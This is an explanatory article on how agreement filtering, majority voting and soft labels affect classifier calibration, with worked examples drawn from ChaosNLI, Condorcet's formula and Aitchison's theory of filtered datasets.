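# Calibration costs of training only on high-agreement examples

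## What are high-agreement examples, soft labels and calibration?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into kinds of animal or comments into toxic and harmless. Developers usually build one by supervised learning, in which they show a model many examples with an answer for each and adjust the model until its output comes close to those answers. Most of the answers come from human annotators, who choose a label for each example from a list and sometimes pick different labels for the same example.

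Standard training expects one label per example, so when annotators disagree, dataset builders often take a vote or discard the example. Either way, the dataset no longer records how much the annotators agreed. This matters because a classifier also assigns a probability to its answer, and a model trained only on these single labels may assign 99% to its answer for a picture that people disagree about.

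Dataset builders have practical reasons to want agreement. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Agreement is easy to compute because it requires only a second set of labels, not an answer key. Interviewees also felt that outsiders would not trust their annotations without a high agreement figure. Some believed their examples were genuinely ambiguous but still needed a single label for each one for the next step.

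### From five votes to a training target

Suppose five annotators label a blurry photograph. Four choose "cat" and one chooses "dog". The image's *vote distribution* is the share of annotators who chose each label, here 80% cat and 20% dog. The image is a *disputed example* because the annotators did not all choose the same label.

Majority voting turns these votes into the *majority label*, "cat". This is a *hard label*, a training target that puts all probability on one label, so the target is 100% cat and the dog vote disappears. Majority voting treats the dog vote as noise because it assumes that all annotators are equally reliable and that their errors fall uniformly at random (*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, 2023).

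A builder could instead pick one of the five annotators at random and use that person's vote. This *sampled label* is also hard, but it has a one in five chance of being "dog", so over many such images the labels roughly match the proportions of the votes.

The builder can instead keep the votes as a *soft label*, a target that spreads probability over several labels. A human soft label is the distribution of people's votes. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected about 50 judgments per image to make human soft labels for 10,000 small photographs, a dataset called CIFAR-10H.

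Finally, the builder can apply an *agreement filter*, which keeps only examples on which all annotators, or at least a set share of them, agree. The examples it keeps are the high-agreement examples. A unanimity filter drops the blurry photograph, but a filter set at 75% keeps it, usually with the majority label.

| Treatment of the 4–1 vote | Target for "cat" | Target for "dog" | Image stays in training? |
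|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Sampled label, four draws in five | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Sampled label, one draw in five | 0% | 100% | Yes |
| Soft label | 80% | 20% | Yes |
| Unanimity filter | none | none | No |

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) groups voting and filtering together as ways of resolving disagreement, but they affect a dataset differently. Voting keeps the blurry photograph and changes its label, so the model trains on a target that overstates how much the annotators agreed. Filtering also changes which examples remain, so the model never trains on this photograph or on most of the others that divided people. After a unanimity filter, the choice of target no longer matters. If every annotator chose "cat", the majority, sampled and soft labels are all 100% cat, so switching to soft labels afterwards recovers none of the disagreement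 that was filtered out.

### Scores, probabilities and distances

For each input, a neural network classifier computes one number per label, its score. A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If zₖ is the score for label k, the probability qₖ is

qₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. Scores of 2.4 for cat and 1.0 for dog give probabilities of about 80% and 20%. Scores of 12.4 and 11.0 give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the scores matters. The model predicts the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

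During training, a penalty measures how badly these probabilities fit the target. The usual penalty is *cross-entropy*. For a target t and model probabilities q,

H(t, q) = −Σₖ tₖ log qₖ

The penalty is the negative sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave each label, each weighted by that label's share of the target. With a hard label, only the chosen label's term is left. If the model gives the photograph 80% cat, its penalty is 0.22 against the majority label and 0.50 against the soft label (with natural logarithms). Although it is the higher of the two, 0.50 is the lowest penalty any prediction can get against an 80–20 target.

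That floor is the *entropy* of the vote distribution p, a measure of how spread out the votes are:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero when everyone agrees, 0.50 for the 4–1 split and 0.69 for an even split between two labels. Whatever cross-entropy the model incurs above the floor is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's distribution lies from the vote distribution:

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

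The KL divergence is zero when the model's probabilities match the soft label. For the blurry photograph, a model that gives 90% to cat has a KL divergence of 0.04, and one that gives 99% has 0.43. The divergence rises steeply when a model leaves almost no probability for a label that people did choose. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, give the relation H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q). Since the votes on an image are fixed, H(p) is fixed too, so a model that lowers its cross-entropy against the soft label lowers its KL divergence by the same amount.

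The *Brier score* is a gentler measure of distance, a sum of squared differences:

Brier = Σₖ (qₖ − rₖ)²

Here r is the reference, which can be a single outcome or, as in Kohli (2026), *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, the whole vote distribution. Researchers average the score over examples, and lower is better. The choice of reference can reverse a ranking. A prediction of 99% cat scores better than a prediction of 80% cat against the majority label (0.0002 versus 0.08), but worse against the votes (0.072 versus 0).

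### Calibration and overconfidence

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often its predictions are right. If a model makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence in each, about 90 should be right. If only 75 are, the model is *overconfident*, meaning that its stated probabilities are higher than the actual frequencies, in this case by 15 percentage points. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a model that is right only 60% of the time is still calibrated if it states 60% confidence.

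Real models state all sorts of confidence levels, and few predictions share exactly the same one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compute the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Bₘ is the m-th bin, |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in it, and n is the total number of predictions. Within each bin, acc is the accuracy and conf is the average confidence. If we add 100 predictions made at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right, to the 100 predictions above, half the predictions have a gap of 15 points and half have none, so the ECE is 7.5 points.

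Measuring calibration requires a way to decide which predictions are right. Predicting "cat" for the blurry photograph is always right when scored against the majority label, but only four times in five when scored against sampled labels. An ECE figure therefore means little without knowing which labels the researchers used.

*Label smoothing* is a way to reduce overconfidence without extra annotators. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) describes it as training on a weighted average of the hard target and a uniform distribution. The developer chooses a small value for α, and with K labels, each label's hard target tₖ becomes (1 − α)tₖ + α/K. With two labels and α = 0.1, every image with the majority label "cat" gets a target of 95% cat and 5% dog, however large the majority was.

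*Temperature scaling* divides a trained model's scores by a single number T, fitted on held-out examples, before the softmax step. A T of 2 lowers the 80% above to about 67%. The highest score stays the highest, so the model's predicted labels and accuracy do not change.

### Natural language inference and ChaosNLI

Much of the research on disagreement uses a language task, *natural language inference*, instead of photographs. An annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis and chooses "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, all five annotators chose "entailment" when the premise described a soccer game with several males playing and the hypothesis was that some men are playing a sport.

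The pair comes from SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). They gathered five labels for each of about 57,000 pairs and accepted any label with at least three votes. Annotators were unanimous on 58% of these pairs. On 2%, no label reached three votes, and the researchers left those pairs out of both training and evaluation. This agreement filter is very mild, since requiring unanimity would have removed about 42%. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) describes MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied texts. It marks pairs without a three-vote label with a dash and also excludes them from standard evaluation.

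Five votes give a coarse picture of opinion. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new votes on each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had backed the majority label, so the resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, contains far more disagreement than ordinary data. It also covers 1,532 items from a related task.

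With 100 votes, the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. In one of these pairs, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the first five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 chose neutral, presumably because headphones can be silent. Other pairs stayed split even with 100 votes. For example, annotators divided 50 to 50 on whether a person gliding under a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

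Unanimity among five annotators is also weak evidence of wider agreement. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 votes on each of 100 SNLI pairs on which the original five annotators had all agreed. The average entropy was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the disputed SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI and zero for unanimity. Some disagreement is expected, because if a fifth of all possible annotators would call the blurry photograph a dog, five picked at random will still be unanimous about a third of the time. So "high-agreement" describes only the annotators who happened to vote, and the wider population may agree less.

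The hundred votes contain some noise. Nie and colleagues screened annotators with easy test items, mixed more of these items into the task, and blocked anyone who scored below 75% on them. The remaining annotators got about 92% of these items right. A 95–5 split in ChaosNLI could therefore come entirely from annotator mistakes, though mistakes can hardly explain a 50–50 split.

### Why annotators disagree

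A vote distribution shows how people split but not why. Harvey and colleagues list five reasons for disagreement, while *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) groups the causes of disagreement under the data, the task and the annotators. For calibration, the most important distinctions are between careless error, ambiguous input, and differing standards or values.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure how much disagreement between annotators comes from careless errors, such as a tired annotator clicking the wrong button. Four annotators labelled 500 items from ChaosNLI and wrote a short explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written which. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by their explanation. Of 878 combinations of an item and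 a label, 749 passed this test, so about 15% were errors in the annotators' own judgement. That is a lot, but much of the disagreement remained, with items averaging 1.5 labels each, down from nearly 1.8.

An ambiguous input does not contain enough information to determine the correct label. The blurry photograph is one example. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives another, in which a post contains a slur that the targeted group has reclaimed. Whether the post is hate speech depends on who wrote it. More careful annotators would not help here, although more context might.

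Annotators who see an example clearly can still disagree about its label because they apply different standards. Sometimes the instructions don't cover a case, so annotators decide for themselves. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", for example, one might label Berlin a place and another an organization. Sometimes the annotators' values differ. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators' moral values influenced their judgments of offensiveness more than their geographic or cultural background did.

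The borders between these causes are blurry. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, discuss a premise about a stadium that is "not large enough" and into which about 40,000 people once squeezed. When asked whether it follows that the stadium doesn't hold many people, three of five annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction. Jiang and de Marneffe attribute the split to uncertainty in the meaning of "many", but an equally plausible explanation is that the annotators had different standards for a big stadium.

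The cause of the disagreement still affects what a model should learn from a 4–1 vote. If the dog vote was a slip, a target of 20% dog teaches the model a doubt that no annotator had. If the photograph is too blurry to tell, the model should have some doubt. When one annotator in five finds a comment offensive, the 20% may measure how their opinions divide rather than how unsure they are, since each of the five could be quite certain.

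## What should a model's confidence match when people disagree?

When a classifier gives a label 80%, the number can mean the probability that the label is correct or the share of people who would choose it. The two can differ greatly on a disputed example, and when they do, the model's confidence can't match both.

Kohli gives a typical split for a natural language inference item, in which 62% of annotators choose entailment, 25% neutral and 13% contradiction. Suppose a test set contains 100 items with exactly this split, and a model predicts that same split for each one. The model matches the majority label on all 100 items with 62% confidence, so it looks underconfident by 38 percentage points. If the labels are instead sampled from the annotators' votes, it is right about 62 times, and its confidence roughly matches its accuracy. Its KL divergence from the vote distribution is zero. A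 model that gives entailment 99% on every item looks underconfident by only 1 point against the majority labels, but overconfident by about 37 points against sampled labels.

Researchers often don't say which of the two meanings they intend. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, collected explanations of calibration from earlier papers and found that the wording usually allows both. One paper explains that if a calibrated model assigns 70% to an event, the event should happen 70% of the time. The "event" could be an annotator choosing the label or the model's prediction being right.

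Checking whether a model is right as often as its confidence implies takes a group of predictions, but whether its confidence matches the votes can be checked on each item. Suppose half the items in a test set split 90–10 and the other half split 60–40, and a model gives the majority label 75% on all of them. If each item's label is sampled from its votes, the model is right 75% of the time, so its ECE is about zero, but its confidence is 15 points away from the vote share on every item.

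Baan and colleagues doubt that one set of probabilities can show both how people divide and whether the model is likely to be wrong. If a model gives two labels 50% each, a user can't tell whether people are evenly divided or the model has learned too little to predict their labels. Baan and colleagues would use the probabilities to describe how people divide, and something else, such as a separate module trained to predict the model's errors, to warn that an answer may be wrong.

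### The argument against calibrating to the majority

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known objection to judging a model's confidence against majority labels.

1. Each item has a distribution of labels that people would give it, and annotators draw their labels independently from that distribution.
2. A classifier that outputs exactly this distribution for every item should count as perfectly calibrated.
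3. The usual way of computing ECE counts a prediction as right when it matches the majority label.
4. The top label of the classifier in premise 2 is always the majority label, so its accuracy against majority labels is 100%.
5. On disputed items, its confidence is below 100%.

So ECE is above zero for a classifier that has no error. To bring its ECE down to zero, a developer would have to move its probabilities away from what people actually think. Premises 3 to 5 are routine steps, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject premise 1 or 2. Premise 2 is the natural one to dispute, because it already assumes that a model should match the votes.

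Baan and colleagues measured this effect on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. Their "oracle" outputs the observed vote shares. Its ECE against majority labels was 25 points, which means the majority label received about 75% of the votes on average. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model they had fine-tuned on SNLI, had an ECE of 14 points, although it predicted the majority label only 74% of the time. By this measure, RoBERTa is better calibrated than the oracle, even though the oracle matches the human votes exactly.

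They propose three replacements, which all compare the model with the votes:

- *DistCE* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. It is zero for a perfect match and can't exceed one.
- *EntCE* is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the votes. A negative value means that the model is more decided than the annotators were.
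- *RankCS* is the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as the voters did.

The table applies them to three possible predictions for the 62/25/13 item.

| Entailment / neutral / contradiction | Shortfall against the majority label | DistCE | EntCE | Same order as the votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 / 25 / 13 | 38 points | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 62 / 13 / 25 | 38 points | 0.12 | 0 | No |
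| 80 / 15 / 5 | 20 points | 0.18 | −0.30 | Yes |

The prediction with the smallest shortfall against the majority label is the furthest from the votes. The middle row shows why one replacement isn't enough, since swapping neutral and contradiction changes neither the entropy nor the top probability.

Temperature scaling looks less effective by these measures than by ECE. With a temperature of 2, RoBERTa's ECE against majority labels fell from 14 points to 3, but its average DistCE only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. The scaled model made fewer very bad predictions but also fewer perfect ones. Its average EntCE went from −0.26 to +0.12, which means it went from too certain to too uncertain. Even these results overstate the benefit, because Baan and colleagues chose the temperature using the test items.

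To gauge what a good score would be, they drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and used the vote shares in that sample as a prediction. These predictions had far smaller errors than either version of RoBERTa. The comparison slightly favors the humans, because the 20 votes are among the 100 they are scored against, but the gap is much too large for this overlap to explain.

Another option is to keep ECE and change only the labels. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) compute ECE against labels sampled from the annotators and average it over 100 random draws. (They call a sampled label the "true label", although a randomly chosen annotator can be mistaken.) They built an artificial dataset with three clusters of points, in which annotators agree about the outer two clusters and split 70–30 on the middle one. They trained a small network on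 the majority labels and then fitted a temperature to the same kind of labels. The fitted temperature was 0.62, and a temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities. This adjustment lowered ECE against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised ECE against sampled labels from 6.3% to 9.6%.

Baan and colleagues concede two weaknesses in their proposal. First, some votes are careless errors, and a measure that treats the votes as the standard gives a model credit for reproducing them. Second, premise 1 assumes a single population. If 60% of annotators belong to a group that always answers one way and 40% to a group that always answers the other way, the 60–40 distribution describes neither group.

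### When disagreement is error

Premise 2 looks much less attractive for a task with a definite answer. If two of five people misread a blood test, a model shouldn't reproduce the 3–2 split in its confidence. The same goes for tasks with a written rule, such as enforcing a social media company's content policy. The company wants to know whether a post breaks the policy, however the annotators feel about it.

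Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) name these two kinds of project in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. *Descriptive* annotation asks people for their own view, as a survey does, so differences between annotators are part of the result. *Prescriptive* annotation asks people to apply one view that the guidelines spell out. Disagreement is then a "call to action", because either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines don't settle the case. In a prescriptive project, a 62/25/13 split is a fault for the dataset builder to fix, not something a model should learn to match.

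In an experiment to show how much the instructions matter, 60 annotators in three groups of 20 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. All the posts came from an older dataset in which the original three annotators had split two to one. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt the post was hateful. The prescriptive group answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. A control group got the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

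| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance, so 0 means agreement no better than random labelling and 1 means perfect agreement. The detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement about posts that Röttger and colleagues had selected because they were disputed. The control group shows that telling people to be objective did not reduce disagreement by itself.

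This complicates both views. A vote distribution depends on the question as well as on the post, so "the share of people who would choose this label" is incomplete without the question they were asked. The prescriptive group's agreement shows that 20 people can apply the same rule consistently, not that the rule gives the right labels. Other guidelines might have produced equally strong agreement on different labels. Röttger and colleagues also accept that no guidelines cover every case, so annotators always have to use some personal judgement.

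Many datasets don't fit either description well. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English datasets of hate speech and other abuse, and judged only five to be very close to either paradigm. Two had no clear alignment, including the one that supplied the posts for the experiment. ChaosNLI also looks like a mixture. Its instructions define entailment as "definitely correct" and warn annotators that a detector will estimate their accuracy, which suggests that there is a right answer. But they also tell uncertain annotators to choose the category they believe is best.

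In VariErr, a natural language inference dataset, Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that on 37.6% of the items, at least one annotator no longer stood by a label and explanation they had given. A model trained to match the annotators' votes would therefore also learn some errors.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the same data to see whether the annotators behaved as if each item had one true answer. The four annotators had also judged one another's labels. Whether one annotator accepts another's label should depend mostly on the item if there is one truth and some items are just hard, but on who is judging whom if people hold different, stable interpretations. In their statistical model, acceptance varied slightly more between judges than between items (standard deviations of 1.08 and 0.97), with additional variation from particular pairs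 of annotators (0.48). Annotators were also less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items than on clear ones, so people seem to disagree on ambiguous items without feeling that they made a mistake.

Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to several individual truths than to one shared truth, but the numbers support a weaker claim, that it has a good deal of both. Differences between items were nearly as large as differences between judges, and four judges are too few to say much about how judges vary in general. Some judges may be stricter than others, and two annotators can agree consistently because they share a bad shortcut, as Chew and colleagues point out.

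### Why a vote share can be the wrong probability of truth

Even when a task has a true answer, the vote share is generally not a reasonable estimate of the probability that the majority label is true.

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely beforehand. Five annotators answer independently, and each is right 80% of the time. Three say A and two say B. If A is true, three annotators were right and two were wrong, and any particular arrangement of such votes has probability 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.02048. If B is true, two were right and three were wrong, which gives 0.8² × 0.2³ = 0.00512. The probability that A is true is therefore

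0.02048 / (0.02048 + 0.00512) = 0.80

The majority label, A, is 80% likely to be true, although only 60% of the annotators chose it. The two votes for B cancel two of the three votes for A, leaving one vote from someone who is right 80% of the time.

List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, discusses the general formula, which goes back to Condorcet. If each voter is right with probability p and the majority leads by m votes, the probability that the majority is right is

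pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ)

The formula includes the margin m but not the number of voters or the vote share. A vote of 507 to 493, with a margin of 14, is therefore stronger evidence than a unanimous vote of 12 to 0, with a margin of 12. The blurry photograph received four votes for "cat" and one for "dog", a margin of 3. If annotators are right 80% of the time, the probability of a cat is 98.5%. If the photograph shows either a cat or a dog, the hard label of 100% cat is closer to that figure than the soft label of 80%.

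That is a point in favour of majority labels, but they are sometimes wrong too. The majority of five such annotators is right about 94% of the time. A model that always gave the majority label 100% confidence would have an ECE of zero against majority labels but would be overconfident by about 6 points against the true answers.

The calculation also depends heavily on its assumptions. List shows that the starting probability matters. If only 10% of comments are toxic, a 3–2 vote for "toxic" from the same annotators means the comment is only 31% likely to be toxic. The margin alone also no longer determines the probability if annotators are better at recognising one answer than the other. The assumption most likely to fail is that annotators make mistakes independently. Five people looking at the same blurry photograph may all be misled by the same pixels, and then their five votes carry little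 more information than one.

If a hundred independent annotators were each right 80% of the time on a two-way question, the true answer would get about 80 votes, and an even split would practically never happen. ChaosNLI contains items on which a hundred people split almost evenly, so the annotators on those items almost certainly weren't all independent and 80% accurate. Such an item may be so hard that people are mostly guessing, or it may have no single answer, and this calculation doesn't distinguish the two.

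### How well do real votes predict the truth?

Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, measured this on 39 datasets labelled by people, including CIFAR-10H. The datasets cover image labelling, sentiment, toxicity and other language tasks. An aggregator turns several annotators' labels for an item into a probability for each possible answer. The simplest one uses the vote shares. Others fit a statistical model of the annotators. For example, Dawid–Skene estimates each annotator's typical mistakes together with the true labels, and GLAD also estimates each item's difficulty. CrowdFM is a neural network trained on synthetic votes.

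Singer and colleagues compared each aggregator's confidence with how often its top answer matched the dataset's reference label. Vote shares were generally underconfident, and the model-based aggregators were generally overconfident.

| Aggregator | Typical error | ECE, all 39 datasets | ECE, six large datasets with many votes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | Underconfident | 12.0% | 12.3% |
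| Dawid–Skene | Overconfident | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| GLAD | Overconfident | 13.7% | 4.9% |
| CrowdFM | Overconfident | 12.5% | 5.1% |

ECE ignores the direction of an error, which is why the figures for all 39 datasets look so alike. The last column covers datasets with at least 1,000 items and an average of at least ten labels per item. The model-based aggregators do much better there, but vote shares don't improve. Singer and colleagues help explain this by proving that, as a crowd of independent annotators grows, its vote shares settle at fixed values that can only be calibrated if the annotators are almost always right. If annotators are right 80% of the time, the majority's share settles near 80% while the majority becomes nearly certain to be right, so extra votes make the underconfidence worse.

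The statistical models are probably overconfident largely because they treat annotators' mistakes as independent. Dawid–Skene assumes that mistakes are unrelated once the true answer is fixed, so when several people share a misunderstanding, it counts the same evidence several times. On 800 sentence pairs with ten human judgements each, vote shares had an ECE of 16.9% and Dawid–Skene 6.8%. When Singer and colleagues had eleven language models label the same pairs, vote shares had an ECE under 2% and Dawid–Skene about 9%. This reversal fits the explanation if language models make many of the same mistakes, which is plausible, but the study didn't test whether that was the cause.

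All of these figures assume that the reference label is correct. That is fairly safe for a photograph of a ship. For toxicity, the reference may just be another judgement made under another set of instructions. In that case, "underconfident" only means that the vote share was lower than the rate at which the majority label matched that judgement.

This is compatible with Baan and colleagues' case for comparing models with the votes. In the 3–2 example, if the crowd is large enough, 80% of people choose the true answer. A model that reports 80% then matches the votes exactly but is far too cautious about which answer is true.

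### Which target did the measure use?

A reader should therefore ask what the researchers compared a model's confidence with before accepting that the model is overconfident or that a method has fixed its overconfidence.

| Comparison | What a good score means |
|---|---|
| ECE against majority labels | The model's confidence matches how often it picks the most popular label |
| ECE against sampled labels | On average, its confidence matches how often a random annotator would agree |
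| KL divergence, Brier score or DistCE against the votes | Its probabilities are close to the vote shares on each item |
| ECE against an independent answer key | Its confidence matches how often it is correct |

The choice can change which method scores better. In Kohli's experiment, a model trained on hard labels and one trained on soft labels ranked in opposite orders under ECE against majority labels and KL divergence from the votes. When an independent answer key exists, such as a later test that confirms a diagnosis, the last row is usually the one that matters to a user. Many value questions that people ask language models have no such key, so researchers can check only whether the model describes the division of opinion correctly.

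## Why does training on agreed labels make a model overconfident?

A classifier trained with cross-entropy learns how often each label appears in its training data. Voting and filtering both change those frequencies, so a model can fit its training labels perfectly and still be overconfident about which labels people would choose.

### Cross-entropy and label frequencies

Suppose the task is to say whether a photograph shows a cat, and the training data contains thousands of similarly blurry photographs that the model can't tell apart. It has to give all of them the same probability q of "yes". If a share f of them have the label "yes", the average penalty is

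L(q) = −f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −f/q + (1 − f)/(1 − q), which is negative when q is below f, zero when q equals f, and positive when q is above f. So the penalty is lowest when the model's probability q equals the label frequency f. With f = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.61 at q = 0.7, but 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. The same holds for more than two labels, because the KL divergence from the label frequencies is zero only when the model's probabilities match them.

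Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that average cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when a model recovers the true distribution of labels for each input. The "true" distribution here is whichever one produced the training labels, so a model trained on labels chosen by vote learns to predict the outcome of the vote.

### Five annotators

Suppose five annotators judge each blurry photograph, and each independently says "yes" with probability 0.7. A randomly chosen annotator says "yes" 70% of the time, so a model trained on sampled labels learns to predict 0.70. A model trained on soft labels learns the same number, because the vote shares vary between photographs but average 70%, and only the average target matters for photographs the model can't tell apart.

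The majority label is "yes" when at least three of the five annotators say so, which has probability

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837

If 70% of people would label an example "yes", a majority of five independent annotators will say "yes" with probability 0.837, so training on majority labels teaches the model 0.837 instead of 0.7. *To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives the general formula for two labels and any odd number of annotators.

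A unanimity filter goes further. All five annotators say "yes" with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.16807 and all five say "no" with probability 0.3⁵ = 0.00243. Of 10,000 such photographs, about 1,681 survive with the label "yes" and 24 with the label "no". The model learns

0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 0.986

A milder filter, which keeps photographs with at least four matching votes, falls in between.

| Training labels | Probability of "yes" that the model learns | Overconfidence against sampled labels | Photographs kept |
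|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled or soft labels | 70.0% | 0 points | 100% |
| Majority labels | 83.7% | 13.7 points | 100% |
| Majority labels, at least four votes agree | 94.5% | 24.5 points | 56% |
| Unanimous labels | 98.6% | 28.6 points | 17% |

Soft labels only partly correct the overconfidence caused by the milder filter. If the builder trains on the vote shares of the remaining photographs instead of their majority labels, the model learns a probability of about 83%, which is still too high because the filter has already removed every 3–2 split.

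### How a unanimity filter changes the log-odds

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, gives the filter formula for any number of labels and annotators. If one annotator chooses label k with probability pₖ, and m annotators vote independently, then label k appears on surviving examples with probability

pₖᵐ / Σⱼ pⱼᵐ

With two labels, the effect is easiest to see in the *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Dividing the formula for "yes" by the formula for "no" gives odds of (p/(1 − p))ᵐ, so

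log-odds after the filter = m × log-odds of one annotator

This is a rearrangement of Aitchison's formula, not a result that Aitchison reports. In the example, 70% corresponds to log-odds of 0.85. Five times that is 4.24, which converts back to 98.6%. With ten annotators it would be 99.98%. An even split stays even because its log-odds are zero, so the filter exaggerates whichever way people lean but can't create a lean. In a softmax classifier, the filter has the same effect as a temperature of 1/m, and a temperature of m would undo it if all the assumptions held exactly. (Training language models on human preferences can also amplify a majority, though by a different route.)

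The two-label formula is also Condorcet's formula for a unanimous vote. Under its assumptions, 98.6% is the right confidence that the unanimous label is true, but it is far too high as the probability that the next annotator will choose that label.

### Selecting on votes and selecting on inputs

Discarding examples doesn't change the label probabilities if the decision to keep an example depends only on the input. In that case, P(label | input, kept) = P(label | input). For example, if a dataset builder kept only bright photographs, annotators would still say "yes" to 70% of any group of bright photographs that had a 70% rate before.

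A unanimity filter breaks this rule because the same votes determine both whether a photograph stays and what its label is. When one annotator says "no" and four say "yes", the filter removes the photograph along with the "no" vote. A builder could avoid this by having five annotators decide which photographs stay and a sixth label them, because the sixth would still say "yes" 70% of the time.

That repair works only if the model can distinguish clear photographs from ambiguous ones. Suppose it can't, and annotators say "yes" with probability 95% on half the photographs and 55% on the other half. The model should then predict 75% for every photograph. But the filter keeps 77% of the clear photographs and only 7% of the ambiguous ones, so the sixth annotator says "yes" to about 92% of the survivors. The model learns to predict 92% and applies that to new, unfiltered photographs.

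Filtering the test set can also hide this overconfidence. Aitchison points out that the filtered probability is the right prediction for a test set filtered the same way, while the single-annotator probability is right for an unfiltered test set with one annotator per example. A developer who filters a dataset before splitting it into training and test sets could therefore measure excellent calibration even if the model assigns 98.6% probability to a label that only 70% of annotators would choose.

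Aitchison's own experiments examined a puzzle in Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many plausible versions of a network. These averages often predict better when researchers artificially concentrate them on the versions that fit the training data best, which is called using a "cold posterior". Aitchison argues that this happens because the people who built the standard datasets filtered them, so each label deserves more weight than one person's label ordinarily would.

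Aitchison ran one test on Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images with about 50 volunteer classifications each. Its creators had selected images by criteria such as brightness, not by agreement. Aitchison took 12,500 images at random and another 12,500 with the highest agreement. Cooling changed the error rate and the log-likelihood by a factor of about three on the high-agreement images, but by only about 20% on the random ones.

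Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, tested the explanation with simulated annotators. Cooling helped when they filtered both the training and test sets, but not when they filtered only the training set, which fits Aitchison's point about test sets. On the real CIFAR-10 dataset, cooling helped only when they also trained on altered copies of the images, even though the dataset's builders had told annotators to reject doubtful photographs. The team also produced a cold posterior effect just by shrinking a training set. The theory therefore explains what strict filtering can do, but a cold posterior effect is poor evidence that a particular dataset was filtered. Noci and colleagues note that dataset builders often tolerate some disagreement, which would weaken the effect.

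### Which examples survive

The examples on which people disagree most are the ones least likely to pass. The table gives the results for five independent annotators.

| Chance that one annotator says "yes" | Majority labels teach | Unanimous labels teach | Examples that survive unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 68% | 88% | 9% |
| 70% | 84% | 98.6% | 17% |
| 80% | 94% | 99.9% | 33% |
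| 95% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | 77% |

If a dataset is half 70% examples and half 95% examples, the 70% examples make up only 18% of what remains after the filter. With unlimited data, a model would still learn the probabilities in the third column, but a real model sees few disputed examples and may extend to them whatever pattern fits the clear ones.

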